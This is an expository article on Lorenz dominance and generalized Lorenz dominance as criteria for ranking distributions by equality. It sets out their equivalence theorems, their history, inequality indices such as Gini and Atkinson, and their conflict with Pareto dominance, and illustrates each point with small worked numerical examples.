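# Lorenz dominance as a fairness criterion and its relation to Pareto dominance

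## What Lorenz dominance compares and how to compute it

Lorenz dominance is a criterion for ranking distributions of income, wealth or welfare by how equal they are. One distribution Lorenz-dominates another if every poorest fraction of the population, such as the poorest tenth or the poorest half, holds at least as large a share of the total in the first as in the second, and at least one such fraction holds a larger share. The name comes from the Lorenz curve, a graph of these shares that Max Otto Lorenz published in 1905. Economists use the criterion to compare countries, years and policies, and computer scientists use a version of it to choose among plans that benefit some people more than others.

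Which of two distributions counts as fairer can depend on the index used to measure inequality. A World Bank handbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, compares two lists of six incomes, (4, 5, 6, 7, 14, 16) and (3.4, 6.1, 6, 6.5, 14, 16), in thousands of dollars. Both add up to 52. The Gini coefficient, an index of the average gap between pairs of incomes, is 0.282 for the first list and 0.280 for the second, so the second looks slightly more equal. Atkinson's index, in a form that reacts more strongly to very low incomes, is 0.127 for the first and 0.132 for the second, so by this index the first looks more equal.

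Adding up the incomes from the bottom explains the disagreement. The poorest person has 4 in the first list and 3.4 in the second, but the poorest two together have 9 in the first and 9.4 in the second, and the poorest three have 15 and 15.5. From the fourth person on, the running totals are the same. Which list is fairer depends on how much a loss at the very bottom matters compared with gains just above it, and each index sets that weight in its formula. Lorenz dominance sets no such weight and leaves this pair unranked. When it does rank a pair, no index that meets four common conditions will rank the pair the other way: the index's value must not depend on who holds which income, the size of the population or the currency, and it must not rise when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one.

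### From a list of amounts to a curve

A distribution is a list of amounts $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, one for each of $n$ people. To draw its curve, sort the list from poorest to richest, write $x_{(1)}$ for the smallest amount, $x_{(2)}$ for the next and so on, and add up from the bottom:

$$S_k = x_{(1)} + x_{(2)} + \dots + x_{(k)}$$

So $S_k$ is what the $k$ poorest people hold between them, and $S_n$ is the total. The Lorenz curve plots these sums as shares of the total. Kleiber (2005), in *The Lorenz curve in economics and econometrics*, gives it as

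$$L\left(\frac{k}{n}\right) = \frac{S_k}{S_n}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n,$$

with straight lines joining the points. The generalized Lorenz curve divides the same sums by the number of people instead:

$$GL\left(\frac{k}{n}\right) = \frac{S_k}{n}$$

The generalized Lorenz curve is the Lorenz curve multiplied by the mean, $S_n/n$, so it ends at the mean instead of at 1. If everyone has the same amount, the Lorenz curve is the straight diagonal from 0 to 1, since the poorest 20% hold 20% of the total. Any inequality puts the curve below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area between the two.

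Three people can receive either A = (2, 4, 6) or B = (3, 4, 5), each listed from poorest to richest. In A the poorest person has 2, the poorest two have 2 + 4 = 6, and all three have 12. In B the sums are 3, 3 + 4 = 7, and 12. Dividing the sums by the total, 12, gives the Lorenz curves, and dividing them by the number of people, 3, gives the generalized Lorenz curves.

| | Poorest person | Poorest two | All three |
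|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sums, A | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Cumulative sums, B | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Lorenz curve, A | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Lorenz curve, B | 1/4 | 7/12 | 1 |
| Generalized curve, A | 2/3 | 2 | 4 |
| Generalized curve, B | 1 | 7/3 | 4 |

B's curve is above A's at the first two points and meets it at the last, so B Lorenz-dominates A. Checking these points is enough because both curves are straight between them.

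If the richest person in A gives one unit to the poorest, the result is B. This is a progressive transfer, in which an amount moves from a richer to a poorer person and the giver does not end up poorer than the receiver. The transfer principle, due to Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, is the axiom that such a transfer improves a distribution. A second axiom, anonymity, is that swapping two people's amounts makes a distribution neither better nor worse. Lorenz curves satisfy anonymity because the amounts are sorted first, so (6, 2, 4) has the same Lorenz curve as A.

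To compare populations of different sizes, Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, copy each list as many times as the other has members, which leaves both curves unchanged. Comparing A with the two-person list (2, 6) takes two copies of A and three of (2, 6). The cumulative sums are 2, 4, 8, 12, 18, 24 for A and 2, 4, 6, 12, 18, 24 for the other list, so A dominates. The method treats a country and two copies of that country as equally good, so population size itself does not count.

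Negative amounts can make the mean zero or negative. Trannoy and Weymark point out that the Lorenz curve does not exist when the mean is zero and is concave instead of convex when the mean is negative, whereas the generalized curve exists in both cases. They cite a study of Israeli kibbutzim, some of which had negative income or wealth in some years.

### Other ways to rank the same lists

Four other rankings come up constantly alongside the Lorenz criterion.

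Pareto dominance compares each person's outcome in one list with the same person's outcome in the other. One list Pareto-dominates another if nobody is worse off in it and at least one person is better off. Neither A nor B Pareto-dominates the other, since the first person is better off in B and the third is better off in A.

Rank dominance, also known as the Suppes–Sen criterion, is Pareto dominance after sorting both lists, so it compares the poorest with the poorest and the richest with the richest, regardless of who they are. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with (4, 2) and (1, 3) in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*. Neither list Pareto-dominates the other, but sorted they become (2, 4) and (1, 3), and the first is larger in both positions.

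Utilitarianism ranks lists by the sum of individual welfare. If the entries of A and B are welfare levels, both lists sum to 12, so they tie.

Leximin compares the worst-off people first, moves to the second worst-off only if there is a tie, and so on. It ranks B above A because 3 is more than 2.

The utilitarian ranking and leximin can compare any two lists of the same length. Pareto dominance, rank dominance and Lorenz dominance are partial orderings, so they leave some pairs unranked. Lorenz dominance doesn't rank two lists whose curves cross, like the two from the World Bank handbook.

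### From a graph of Prussian incomes to a test of welfare

Lorenz was about to finish his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin when his article, "Methods of Measuring the Concentration of Wealth", appeared in June 1905. According to Kleiber, it was apparently his only publication in a scientific journal. Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, describes the article's two worked examples. The first compares Prussian incomes in 1892 and 1901; the curves do not cross, and incomes are more concentrated in 1901. The second uses ten invented incomes to produce two curves that cross. Lorenz applied the method to both income and wealth. He put the share of income on the horizontal axis, so his curves lie above the diagonal, unlike modern ones. The term "Lorenz curve" first appeared in a 1912 textbook by King. Two years later, Corrado Gini complained that curves that cross cannot be ranked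 and that a graph does not give a single number, which his own ratio did.

For decades most economists used the Lorenz curve to describe inequality. Its use as a welfare criterion dates from 1970, when Anthony Atkinson linked higher Lorenz curves, for a fixed total, to higher welfare under a class of welfare functions. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, call the result surprising because nobody had thought of the curve mainly as a basis for value judgements. Serge-Christophe Kolm had put forward similar ideas in 1969. Aaberge and sixteen co-authors (2017) recall that Atkinson learned of Kolm's paper only after a journal had accepted his own. Anthony Shorrocks in 1983 and Nanak Kakwani in 1984 then used the generalized curve to compare distributions with different totals.

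### Two criteria under one name

Because of this history, "Lorenz dominance" can mean either of two things. Foster and colleagues define them side by side. In the terms used above, $x$ Lorenz-dominates $y$ if

$$\frac{S_k(x)}{S_n(x)} \ge \frac{S_k(y)}{S_n(y)} \quad \text{for all } k,$$

and $x$ generalized Lorenz-dominates $y$ if

$$S_k(x) \ge S_k(y) \quad \text{for all } k,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one $k$ in each case. (Both formulas assume the same number of people in each list. Without the strictness requirement the dominance is weak.) If the totals are equal, the two tests divide by the same number or by none, and they always agree. B dominates A in both senses.

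When totals differ, Lorenz dominance and generalized Lorenz dominance can rank two lists in opposite orders. Doubling everything in A gives (4, 8, 12). The cumulative shares stay at 1/6, 1/2 and 1, so B still Lorenz-dominates the doubled list. But the doubled list's cumulative sums are 4, 12 and 24, above B's 3, 7 and 12, so it generalized Lorenz-dominates B. All three people also have more in the doubled list than in B. The share test leaves out the difference in totals by design because, as Kleiber notes, rescaling to shares makes currency and inflation irrelevant.

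Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training module for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, show how this can mislead a policy analyst. They start from five incomes, (3, 6, 9, 12, 15), and take two units from the richest person without giving them to anyone. The poorest person's share rises from 6.7% to 7.0% and the share of the poorest four rises from 66.7% to 69.8%, so the new distribution Lorenz-dominates the old one. The generalized curve coincides with the old one up to the fourth person and ends lower, at a mean of 8.6 instead of 9. In another of their examples, the third person of the original five gains two units and nobody loses. The Lorenz curves cross, because the poorest two now hold a smaller share of a larger total, while the new generalized curve is nowhere lower and is higher from the third person on. A distribution with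 a lower mean can never generalized Lorenz-dominate one with a higher mean, because its generalized curve ends lower.

Computer scientists mostly use "Lorenz dominance" to mean the second test. Michailidis and colleagues, who train software to plan transport lines, define the "Lorenz vector" of a list as its cumulative sums $(S_1, \dots, S_n)$ and say that one list Lorenz-dominates another when its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. They take the definition from *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013). *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021), on recommendation systems, and *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) use the term the same way. A few papers point out that the meaning has changed. *An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios* (2012) explains that the original notion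 covered only lists with the same average and that the generalized version covers any pair. *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (2026) notes in a footnote that its "Lorenz dominance" can compare bundles of different total size.

The newer usage is not universal. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) studies how to divide an estate among people with competing claims, and its definition of Lorenz dominance requires equal totals. This requirement excludes no divisions in that setting, because the estate is fixed.

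From here on, "Lorenz dominance" refers to shares and "generalized Lorenz dominance" to cumulative amounts, whatever label a source prefers.

Statisticians often write the order the other way round, so that in Kleiber's notation the "greater" distribution is the more unequal one. The meaning of "Lorenz-dominant" also varies. In *Stable and Fair Random Allocations*, a Lorenz-dominant bundle dominates every available alternative. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, define a Lorenz-dominant list as one that no other list dominates. This is a weaker condition, since a list whose curve crosses all the others would meet it, and it is more commonly called Lorenz efficiency. Below, a Lorenz-dominant outcome is a feasible outcome that weakly dominates every other feasible outcome in the generalized sense. Such an outcome may not exist.

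### What can go in the list

The entries need not be amounts of money. Trannoy and Weymark interpret them as utilities and add that income, wealth or any other single measure of well-being would do. Chang and colleagues study kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Each entry there is the probability that a lottery over possible exchanges will include a given patient-donor pair. For Michailidis and colleagues, an entry can be the benefit that a planned transport line brings to one social group.

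The choice affects what an "equal" list means. If two patients each have a one-in-two chance of getting a kidney, their list, (1/2, 1/2), is perfectly equal, although after the draw one may have a kidney and the other none. A list with one entry per group leaves out any inequality within the groups.

Every use of the curve also assumes that amounts are comparable between people, because sorting people from poorest to richest requires a common scale. Pareto dominance doesn't need this assumption, because it only compares each person's amount in one list with the same person's amount in the other. Suppose that the first person's amounts in A and B turn out to be in a unit ten times as large as everyone else's. On a common scale, A is then (20, 4, 6) and B is (30, 4, 5), which sort to (4, 6, 20) and (4, 5, 30). The poorest person now holds 13% of the total in A and 10% in B, and the poorest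 two hold 33% and 23%, so A Lorenz-dominates B, the reverse of the earlier verdict. The generalized curves cross. Neither list Pareto-dominates the other, as before, because the first person still prefers B and the third still prefers A.

Incomes are measured in a common unit, but the same income may not benefit everyone equally. Trannoy and Weymark therefore tie the welfare interpretation of the curve to what they call homogeneous populations, in which everyone gets the same utility from a given income. A person with a costly disability and a healthy person with the same income rank equally in a sorted list of incomes, but would not in a sorted list of welfare.

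## Theorems for equal totals: transfers, concave welfare and the Lorenz curve

B = (3, 4, 5) came out ahead of A = (2, 4, 6) on two tests. Its running totals are nowhere lower, and a single transfer from the richest person to the poorest turns A into B. If the second test allows a series of such transfers, the two tests agree for every pair of distributions with the same total and the same number of people. One distribution passes both tests against another exactly when, for every concave function of income, the sum of the function over all people is at least as high.

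### Four equivalent statements

Let $x$ and $y$ be lists of $n$ amounts with the same total. The following statements are either all true or all false:

1. $x$ weakly Lorenz-dominates $y$, that is, $S_k(x) \ge S_k(y)$ for every $k$.
2. A finite number of progressive transfers and swaps of places turns $y$ into $x$.
3. $\sum_i u(x_i) \ge \sum_i u(y_i)$ for every concave function $u$.
4. $W(x) \ge W(y)$ for every Schur-concave welfare function $W$.

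A function $u$ is concave if its slope never rises, so an extra unit adds no more at a high income than at a low one. The square root and any straight line are concave. A welfare function $W$ assigns one number to a list of amounts. It is Schur-concave (named after the mathematician Issai Schur) if swapping two people's amounts leaves the number unchanged and a progressive transfer never lowers it. Examples include the lowest amount in the list and, when all amounts are positive, their product.

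In *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, Mosler works instead with indices of disparity, which fall when welfare rises, and calls them S-convex if they satisfy anonymity and the transfer principle. Mathematicians also name the relation in the opposite direction, saying that the more unequal list $y$ *majorizes* $x$.

For A and B, the sums of square roots are 5.86 and 5.97, the lowest amounts are 2 and 3, and the products are 48 and 60. B has the higher value on all three measures, as the theorem requires.

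### Why the statements are equivalent

To get from the curves to the transfers, sort both lists from poorest to richest. If they differ, there is a first position $j$ from the bottom where $x_j < y_j$, because the totals are equal. There must also be a position below $j$ where $x$ is larger than $y$, or else $S_j(x)$ would be smaller than $S_j(y)$. Let $i$ be the nearest such position. In $y$, person $i$ has less than the target amount $x_i$ and person $j$ has more than the target $x_j$. Move money from $j$ to $i$ until one of them reaches the target.

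Nobody changes rank. The new list is still weakly dominated by $x$, because the running totals of $x$ between $i$ and $j$ were ahead by at least the amount moved. The same step can therefore be repeated. Each transfer settles at least one position and the last settles two, so $n - 1$ transfers are always enough. For example, turning (1, 4, 6, 9) into (3, 4, 5, 8) takes two transfers. The third person gives 1 to the first, which makes (2, 4, 5, 9), and then the fourth person gives 1 to the first.

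Getting from transfers to Schur-concave functions takes no work, since the definition of these functions says that transfers and swaps never lower them.

Sums of a concave function are Schur-concave, so statement 4 implies statement 3. Swaps don't change a sum. If an amount $d$ moves from a person with $b$ to a person with $a$, where $d \le b - a$, then

$$u(a+d) - u(a) \ \ge\ u(b) - u(b-d),$$

because the receiver's gain lies on a part of the curve that is at least as steep. With square roots, the poorest person in A gains 0.32 and the richest loses 0.21.

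It remains to get back from concave sums to the Lorenz curve. The tool is the function $\min(x, t)$, which equals the income up to a ceiling $t$ and stays at $t$ above it. This function is concave. For any $k$, the $k$ poorest people contribute at most their own incomes to the sum and the others at most $t$ each. Set $t$ equal to the $k$-th smallest amount in $y$. For $y$ the bound is then exact, so

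$$S_k(x) + (n-k)t \ \ge\ \sum_i \min(x_i, t) \ \ge\ \sum_i \min(y_i, t) \ =\ S_k(y) + (n-k)t.$$

Statement 3 supplies the inequality in the middle. Subtracting $(n-k)t$ from both ends leaves $S_k(x) \ge S_k(y)$, which is statement 1.

On a finite list, any concave function equals a straight line plus a sum of these capped functions $\min(x, t)$ with positive weights. The straight line adds the same amount to both lists because their totals are equal, so checking the capped functions is enough to check every concave function. Equal totals are also why $u$ need not be increasing here. With unequal totals, the straight line can add different amounts to the two lists.

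If $t$ is a poverty line, $t - \min(x, t)$ is a person's shortfall from it. For equal totals, weak Lorenz dominance therefore means that the dominating distribution's combined shortfall is no larger at every poverty line. With a line at 5, the combined shortfall is 4 in A and 3 in B.

### Who proved which part

The mathematics is older than its use in economics. G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya introduced majorization in 1929 and 1934, and Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, credit them with the lemma that connects Lorenz dominance to transfers. Le Breton (1991), in *Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics*, finds the later history hard to write, but judges that Kolm, in 1967 and 1969, was the first to see how such results could be used in welfare economics. Atkinson's 1970 theorem covered welfare functions that add up the same increasing concave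 function of each person's income.

Welfare need not be a sum, however. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett's *Notes on the measurement of inequality* (1973) and Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Some further results on the measurement of inequality* (1973) extended the result to wider classes of welfare functions, which is the step from statement 3 to statement 4. Le Breton says that Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett also rediscovered the lemma about transfers.

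The extension matters because a sum of concave functions need not express any concern for fairness. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, point out that under such a sum a distribution is desirable only because it produces more total welfare. Someone with this view favours B because a unit of income does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Someone else may care about the gaps between people as such, and use a welfare function that is not a sum. If both accept anonymity and the transfer principle, they agree on every pair of distributions that the Lorenz curves rank.

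### The same theorem about risk

The September 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* included both Atkinson's article and one by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz on what it means for one gamble to be riskier than another. Gajdos and Weymark show that the two articles contain the same equivalences, apart from their economic interpretations.

We can read A as a lottery with prizes 2, 4 and 6, and B as a lottery with prizes 3, 4 and 5, where the three prizes in each lottery are equally likely. The average prize is 4 in both. A concave $u$ is then the utility function of a person who dislikes risk, and statement 3 means that every such person weakly prefers B. The reverse of a progressive transfer is a *mean-preserving spread*, which moves probability from the middle of the distribution to its ends without changing the average.

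In a further test by Rothschild and Stiglitz, one lottery is riskier than another if it equals the other plus noise that averages zero for every prize. By this test, A is riskier than B. We can get A by drawing a prize from B and tossing a fair coin to turn a 3 into 2 or 4, a 4 into 2 or 6, and a 5 into 4 or 6. Each toss leaves the expected prize unchanged, and the final prizes are 2, 4 and 6 with equal probability, as in A.

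The coin tosses can also be read as averaging incomes. Each income in B is the average of two incomes in A, since 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, 4 between 2 and 6, and 5 between 4 and 6. Mosler lists such averaging as another condition equivalent to majorization. The more equal list results from multiplying the other by a table of non-negative weights whose rows and columns each add up to 1.

For distributions with infinitely many possible values, Rothschild and Stiglitz could show only that spreads can turn one distribution into something arbitrarily close to the other. Gajdos and Weymark note that a broader definition of a spread, due to Mark Machina and John Pratt, makes the result exact. For finite lists, the result is exact without this change.

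It is less clear how much the parallel between inequality and risk justifies. Mosler describes an evaluator who supposes that they are equally likely to occupy each position in society, and for whom aversion to inequality is aversion to risk. But a lottery gives one person one prize, while a distribution gives all the incomes to different people at the same time, and one may object to inequality without imagining a lottery. The theorem does not depend on Mosler's interpretation. As Gajdos and Weymark put it, the planner's $u$ need not be anybody's actual utility function.

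### What the criterion commits one to

Anonymity requires ignoring who holds which income and how they came to hold it. If a reform swaps the incomes of the richest and poorest tenths, the Lorenz curve does not change.

Most of the criterion's content comes from the transfer principle, which applies at every income level. A transfer from a billionaire to a millionaire counts as an improvement, just as one from a millionaire to a pauper does. A transfer counts even if it leaves the poorest person further behind the next poorest. For example, moving half a unit from the richest person in A to the middle one gives (2, 4.5, 5.5), which widens the gap at the bottom from 2 to 2.5. Some participants in experiments reject the principle, and some theorists have proposed replacements. Mosler and Pietro Muliere require approval only of transfers from people above a fixed income line to people below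 it, with nobody crossing the line. Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005), in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition*, substitute less demanding requirements based on income differences and on people's deprivation or satisfaction.

Scale invariance is the rule that multiplying every income by the same number leaves inequality unchanged. The theorem does not depend on this rule, which has no effect when totals are equal. It matters when we compare income shares in a rich and a poor country. Under it, A and its doubled version are equally unequal, although every gap is twice as wide. Hugh Dalton thought in 1920 that proportional increases make inequality worse and that equal additions to every income reduce it. Kolm discussed the rule that equal additions leave inequality unchanged, and called indices that follow it "leftist" and scale-invariant indices "rightist". Mosler describes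 a continuum of compromises between the two, which Walter Bossert and Andreas Pfingsten developed. Schwartz and Winship accept scale invariance but suspect that a substantial minority would not.

Replication invariance, the rule that copying a whole population leaves inequality unchanged, is also open to dispute. If one of five people has everything, two copies of this society make a population of ten in which two people have half each. John David Martin and Louis Gray objected in 1971 that the five are as unequal as they could be, while the ten would be more unequal if one person took everything. Schwartz and Winship answer that one owner among a thousand people is much more unequal than one owner among five. The Gini coefficient is consistent with their view, since it is 0.8 for both the five people and the two copies, and 0.999 for one owner among a thousand.

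The criterion is also transitive, so if $x$ dominates $y$ and $y$ dominates $z$, then $x$ dominates $z$. Intuitive preferences can lack this property. Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, gives the example of (5, 9), (6, 6) and (6, 7). Someone may prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and 14 is more than 13. These preferences form a cycle. Lorenz dominance cannot produce one, because it compares numbers at each point of the curve. It ranks (6, 6) first, (6, 7) second and (5, 9) third, since the poorer person's share is 50%, 46% and 36% respectively.

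The cost of being transitive without favouring any particular $u$ is that the ranking is incomplete.

### When the curves cross

Let C = (1, 5, 6) and D = (2, 3, 7), which both add up to 12. The running totals are 1, 6, 12 for C and 2, 5, 12 for D, so D is ahead at the first point and C at the second. By the theorem, some concave functions must therefore have a larger sum for C and others a larger sum for D. For example, the sum of $\min(x, 5)$ is 11 for C and 10 for D, while the sum of $\min(x, 2)$ is 5 for C and 6 for D. A person's preference depends on whether they worry about shortfalls below 5, which favors C, or below 2, which favors D.

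If the poorest person in A = (2, 4, 6) gives 1 to the middle person, the result is C. If the middle person instead gives 1 to the richest, the result is D. Both transfers go from a poorer person to a richer one, so A dominates both C and D. To rank C against D, one has to decide which transfer does more harm.

Many familiar indices have the same value for C and D. Subtracting each of C's amounts from 8 gives D's amounts, 7, 3 and 2, so D is the mirror image of C. Any index that depends only on the mean and the spread of the amounts, and that treats spread above the mean like spread below it, is therefore equal for the two lists. Both have a variance of 14/3 and a Gini coefficient of 0.278.

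### Ways to complete the ranking

Dalton opened *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* in 1920 by remarking that most people agreed that inequality should fall but did not agree on how to measure it. An index ranks every pair of distributions by adding a judgement that the four axioms do not contain.

The judgement behind the Gini coefficient concerns ranks. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) points out that one can derive the coefficient from a welfare function that weights incomes by rank, with the largest weight on the poorest. For three people the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. C scores (5 + 15 + 6)/9 = 2.89, and so does D. This score is the *equal-equivalent income*, the amount that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The Gini coefficient is the fraction by which it falls short of the mean.

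The Gini's weights depend only on rank, so a transfer's effect depends on how many places separate giver and receiver. Suppose eight people have incomes of 0, 10, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 30. Moving one unit from the person with 30 to the person with 20 lowers the Gini five times as much as moving one unit from the person with 10 to the person with 0, although both pairs' incomes are 10 apart, which is a strange result if the aim is to relieve the poorest.

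The coefficient can also miss differences at the top of the distribution. In *Higher-order Gini indices*, Han, Wang and Wu (2025) found that the Gini coefficients for wealth in China, Canada and the United Kingdom have been close since 2010, although the richest 1% and 10% hold larger shares in China. Their alternative replaces the Gini coefficient's average gap between two people with the average gap between the richest and poorest of $n$ randomly drawn people. With $n = 10$, it ranks China as more unequal than the other two. It still gives C and D the same value because it too treats mirror images alike.

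Atkinson's index measures the same kind of shortfall from the mean, but it calculates the equal-equivalent income from a sum of concave functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* credits the general method of deriving an index from a welfare function to Kolm. The formula is

$$I_\varepsilon(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)},$$

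where $\mu$ is the mean. When $\varepsilon = 1$, the geometric mean takes the place of the bracket and its exponent. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the aversion to inequality. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it is worth taking a small sum from one person to help another with half the income even if half the money is lost on the way. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, about 71% of it has to arrive.

But someone has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the choice can decide the ranking, as it does for C and E = (2, 2, 8). With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the index is 0.102 for C and 0.111 for E, so it ranks C as more equal. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it is 0.223 for C and 0.206 for E, so the order reverses. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, the index reaches its maximum if even one person has no income, whatever the others have.

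Another approach adds a principle but still leaves some pairs of distributions unranked. Kolm proposed in 1976 that a transfer between two people a fixed amount apart should count for more the poorer they are. Shorrocks and Foster (1987) made this precise by pairing a progressive transfer among poorer people with a regressive one among richer people, in sizes that leave the variance unchanged. An inequality index is *transfer-sensitive* if such a pair of transfers always lowers it. Such a pair turns C into D: the middle person in C gives 1 to the poorest, which makes A, and then the middle person in A gives 1 to the richest. Every transfer-sensitive index, including Atkinson's for every positive $\varepsilon$, therefore ranks D as less unequal than C. C and E stay unranked, because E's Lorenz curve starts out higher than C's but E has the larger variance.

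Aaberge and Mogstad (2010), in *Robust Inequality Comparisons*, measure the distance between giver and receiver by the number of people between them instead of the income gap. *Second-degree upward dominance* compares the areas under two Lorenz curves accumulated from the left, which gives more weight to the poor end, while *second-degree downward dominance* accumulates from the right and gives more weight to the rich end. The areas up to the poorest third, the poorest two thirds and the whole population are 1/72, 8/72 and 26/72 for C and 2/72, 9/72 and 26/72 for D, so D dominates C upward. Aaberge and Mogstad prove that if two distributions have equal Gini coefficients, as C and D do, and one dominates the other upward, then the other dominates it downward, so C dominates D downward.

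| Criterion | More equal of C and D | More equal of C and E |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz dominance | unranked | unranked |
| Gini coefficient | tie | C |
| Atkinson's index, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ | D | C |
| Atkinson's index, $\varepsilon = 1$ | D | E |
| All transfer-sensitive indices | D | unranked |
| Second-degree upward dominance | D | unranked |
| Second-degree downward dominance | C | C |

If second-degree dominance leaves a pair of distributions unranked, one can accumulate again, to the third degree and beyond. As the degree rises, upward dominance approaches a rule that depends only on the poorest person's share, and downward dominance approaches one that depends only on the richest person's. The weights can become absurd well before either limit. For the earnings of Norwegian men, second-degree downward dominance ranks 1980 as more equal than 1970. Upward dominance gives the opposite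 ranking only at the 22nd degree or higher, and an index of the 22nd degree gives the person at the 30th percentile 1,640 times the weight of the median person.

The choice of index affects how countries rank. Schwartz and Winship compared the Gini coefficient with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) on income data for twelve countries around 1950. Both indices obey the transfer principle, but they ranked ten of the 66 pairs of countries differently. A panel of experts can't settle the choice by an ordinary voting rule either. Le Breton and Trannoy (1987), in *Measures of Inequality As an Aggregation of Individual Preferences about Income Distribution*, proved a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for inequality rankings. No rule can combine several complete rankings into one while respecting unanimity, judging each pair only by how the experts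 rank that pair, and giving no expert the power to dictate the result.

### The ordering by area

Another approach is to look for axioms that only one index satisfies. Aaberge (1993), in *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings*, does this for the Gini coefficient, which ranks Lorenz curves by the area under them. The axioms are completeness, continuity, respect for Lorenz dominance and two independence axioms. To explain one of the independence axioms, Aaberge supposes that two societies each levy the same flat tax and pay the revenue back in the same pattern, for instance in equal amounts per head. This tax axiom requires that doing so never change which society ranks as more equal. It concerns averages of income shares at each population share, while the other axiom, dual independence, concerns averages of population shares at each income share. Aaberge notes that in societies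 with only two income levels, people who accept the tax axiom alone will care more about how many are poor, while people who accept dual independence alone will care more about how small the poor's share of income is.

Aaberge's proof derived a formula from each independence axiom and then showed that only the Gini coefficient fits both. Wei found counterexamples to both formulas. For example, a ranking that divides the curve's height at each point by the population share there gives the bottom of the curve a weight that grows without limit, yet it satisfies the tax axiom and all the others except dual independence. Wei first repaired the proof by adding a regularity condition that looked ad hoc beside the other axioms, then proved the result without it in *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (October 2026). The result is that any complete, transitive and continuous ranking of Lorenz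 curves that respects weak dominance, satisfies both independence axioms and is not indifferent between all curves must rank them by area.

Wei places the moral content of the result in the dominance axiom and treats the other axioms as structural requirements borrowed from decision theory. The tax axiom seems to have some moral content too. Atkinson's index with $\varepsilon = 1$ ranks E = (2, 2, 8) as more equal than C = (1, 5, 6). Suppose both societies levy a 50% tax and return the revenue in equal amounts. E becomes (3, 3, 6), with an index of 0.055, and C becomes (2.5, 4.5, 5), with an index of 0.042, so C now ranks as more equal. An evaluator who gives great weight to very low incomes has a reason for reversing the ranking, since the poorest person in C now has 2.5 instead of 1. The tax axiom does not allow this reversal, so anyone who accepts it has already rejected Atkinson's way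 of weighing poverty.

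## Theorems for unequal totals: how the Lorenz, Pareto, utilitarian and leximin rankings relate

With a fixed total, one person can gain only if another loses. When totals differ, Lorenz dominance can rank one distribution above another that gives every person more, as it ranked (3, 4, 5) above (4, 8, 12).

Let F = (2, 4, 12), which is A = (2, 4, 6) with six more units for the richest person. F Pareto-dominates A, because one person gains and nobody loses. But the poorest person's share falls from 17% to 11%, and the share of the poorest two falls from 50% to 33%, so A Lorenz-dominates F. The list (1, 1, 1) also Lorenz-dominates A, although all three people have less. Philosophers call a change *levelling down* if it increases equality only by making people worse off.

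Le Breton points out that a distribution's welfare depends on both the total and how it is divided among people, and that inequality measurement concerns only the division. The Lorenz curves correctly show that F is more unequal than A, but this doesn't imply that A is better.

Electricity grid operators can run into this problem. On a sunny day, rooftop solar panels may produce more power than a local grid can carry, so the operator has to limit what some households generate. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) considers an operator who picks the plan with the lowest Gini coefficient. If one plan gives two households utilities of 2 and 1 and another gives them 1 each, this operator picks the equal plan, which halves the first household's utility without helping the second. Matt and colleagues add that the variance and Jain's index,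 another measure of evenness, can lead to similar conflicts.

The loss can be much larger than in their example. Their model lets the operator cut any household's output further at any time, so the operator can always choose a plan that leaves every household with the same tiny output. If utility equals output, that plan has a Gini coefficient of 0. Some fairness rules for recommendation systems also lower everyone's utility.

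Matt and colleagues respond by requiring that a plan rank higher if every household prefers it, and they do not compare utility between households. Their rule measures each household's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. Generalized Lorenz dominance still compares people with one another, but avoids the conflict by using amounts instead of shares.

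### Shorrocks's theorem

The generalized Lorenz test compares running totals from the poorest person upwards:

| | Poorest person | Poorest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A = (2, 4, 6) | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| B = (3, 4, 5) | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| F = (2, 4, 12) | 2 | 6 | 18 |

F now dominates A, and A dominates (1, 1, 1), so both conflicts with Pareto dominance disappear. B and F are unranked because B is ahead at the first two points and F is ahead at the last.

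A running total is a cumulative share multiplied by the overall total. So if one list's Lorenz curve is nowhere lower than another's and its total is no smaller, its running totals are nowhere lower either. The converse fails, since F dominates A even though F's Lorenz curve is lower.

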